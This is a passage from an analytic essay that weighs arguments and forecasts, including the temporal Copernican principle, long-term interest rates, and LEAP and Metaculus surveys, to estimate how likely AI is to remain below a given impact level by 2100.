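Some people distrust any forecast of a huge change in their own lifetimes. The writer Freddie deBoer calls this the temporal Copernican principle, after Copernicus, who showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. DeBoer assumes that the human species will last about 300,000 years and that a lucky person lives for 100. The chance that the most important period in history overlaps with a given life is then 100 in 300,000, or about 0.03% (deBoer wrote 0.33%). He suspects that people believe otherwise because they want their own times to matter.

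Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that this calculation works only for events that are equally likely every year, such as asteroid strikes. Inventions depend on people and on earlier inventions, so they are much more common in some centuries than in others. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Alexander estimates that about 20% of all economic growth has happened during deBoer's lifetime, counting each doubling of output equally.

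After also looking at productivity, Alexander settled on 15% as the chance that any one great technological advance falls within deBoer's lifetime. Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubles this to about 30% for another change of that size. (Two independent chances of 15% actually give 28% for at least one, which makes no practical difference.)

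The same method gives an estimate for 2100. If the world economy grows by 2% a year until then, it will go through about 27% as many doublings as in all of history so far. Since there have been two revolutions in all of history, we would expect about 0.53 more by 2100, which gives a 41% chance of at least one. This estimate is crude and covers every technology, not just AI, but it is more than a thousand times deBoer's figure. It still leaves a 59% chance that no technology reaches level 9.

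Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) adds that the present is already exceptional. If the economy kept growing by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth at this rate can therefore last for only a small part of human history, and we live in that part. This is a strong reply to the claim that our time can't be special, but growth could also end in stagnation or collapse, so it isn't evidence that AI will transform society.

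deBoer's argument applies only to the high threshold. A technology at level 8 is a candidate for technology of the century, so most centuries should have at least one. Someone can therefore expect AI to reach level 8 by 2100 without believing that this century is unusual.

### What interest rates can tell us

Investors have much stronger incentives than traders on Manifold. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used long-term interest rates to work out whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case, savings fall and borrowers have to offer higher interest. A simple version of the relationship, leaving out the risk of death, is

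r = ρ + γg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer.

If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In early 2023, the American government paid about 1.5% above inflation on 30-year bonds. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, within thirty years.

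Investors could be wrong, and those who expect a catastrophe would have little time to spend any profits. But if many rich investors expected growth of 30% a year, they could make money by selling long-term bonds, and rates would rise. The 30-year rate rose to roughly 2.5% by 2025, which could partly reflect AI, but government borrowing explains the rise at least as well.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by examining bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release made investors expect transformative AI sooner, long-term yields should have risen. They fell instead, and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of growth or became less worried about extreme outcomes. But there were few releases, and other news may have affected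 the bonds.

Low interest rates are therefore some evidence against explosive growth in the next few decades. But they don't help us judge whether AI will reach level 7 or 8. If AI added half a percentage point to annual growth, output in 2100 would be 45% higher than without it, which could easily put AI at level 8. With γ at 1, interest rates would rise by only half a point. The formula missed the actual rate in 2023 by about 1.5 points with no AI involved, so an effect of half a point would be too small to detect with it. And a 30-year bond sold in 2026 matures in 2056, so its price is little evidence about the rest of the century.

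### From published forecasts to a range

Using these forecasts for 2100 requires choosing one threshold and one date, converting each forecast to them, and then adjusting for its faults. If the question is whether AI will stay below level 8 until 2100, the forecasts about AGI and very fast growth can't be used, because level 8 requires neither and nobody knows how to convert those forecasts.

The LEAP forecasts stop at 2040, so extending each one to 2100 means multiplying it by the chance that AI which had not reached level 8 by 2040 would not reach it in the next sixty years either. That chance was 30% if most experts doubted only how fast AI would progress, and a little over 50% if many doubted the technology itself. The table uses 30% to 55%.

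For Metaculus, the low estimate keeps the published median of 11.8%, and the high estimate raises it to 18% because the mean would probably be higher. The question ends in 2050, so AI that had fizzled by then would have had longer to have large effects. The table therefore uses a 50% to 75% chance that it stays below level 8 from then until 2100.

| Forecast | Published chance | Chance of staying below level 8 afterwards | Below level 8 until 2100 |
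|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 30% by 2040 | 30–55% | 9–17% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% by 2040 | 30–55% | 10–19% |
| American public in LEAP, 2025 | 57% by 2040 | 30–55% | 17–31% |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | 11.8% by 2050, or 18% after adjustment | 50–75% | 6–14% |

The table leaves out Manifold because a few trades could move its price from 20% to under 1%. The public's forecast deserves less weight than the others because it is older and the public underestimated progress in AI even more than the experts did. That forecast is still a reason not to set the upper limit too low.

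The remaining faults could make the forecasts too high or too low. Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, which is a reason to reduce the lowest figure from 6% to about 5%. But companies have overestimated how quickly AI would change their workforces, and people who study AI for a living may think it more important than it is. Raising the superforecasters' upper figure from 19% to 25% allows for both.

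The result is a range of 5% to 25%. The sizes of these adjustments are judgements, and somebody else could reasonably set the lower limit at 3% or the upper limit at 30%. Much of the range's width comes from uncertainty about whether AI would recover after a disappointing start, which none of the surveys covered. LEAP could narrow the range by asking its panellists how likely AI would be to reach level 8 by 2100 if it hadn't done so by 2040.
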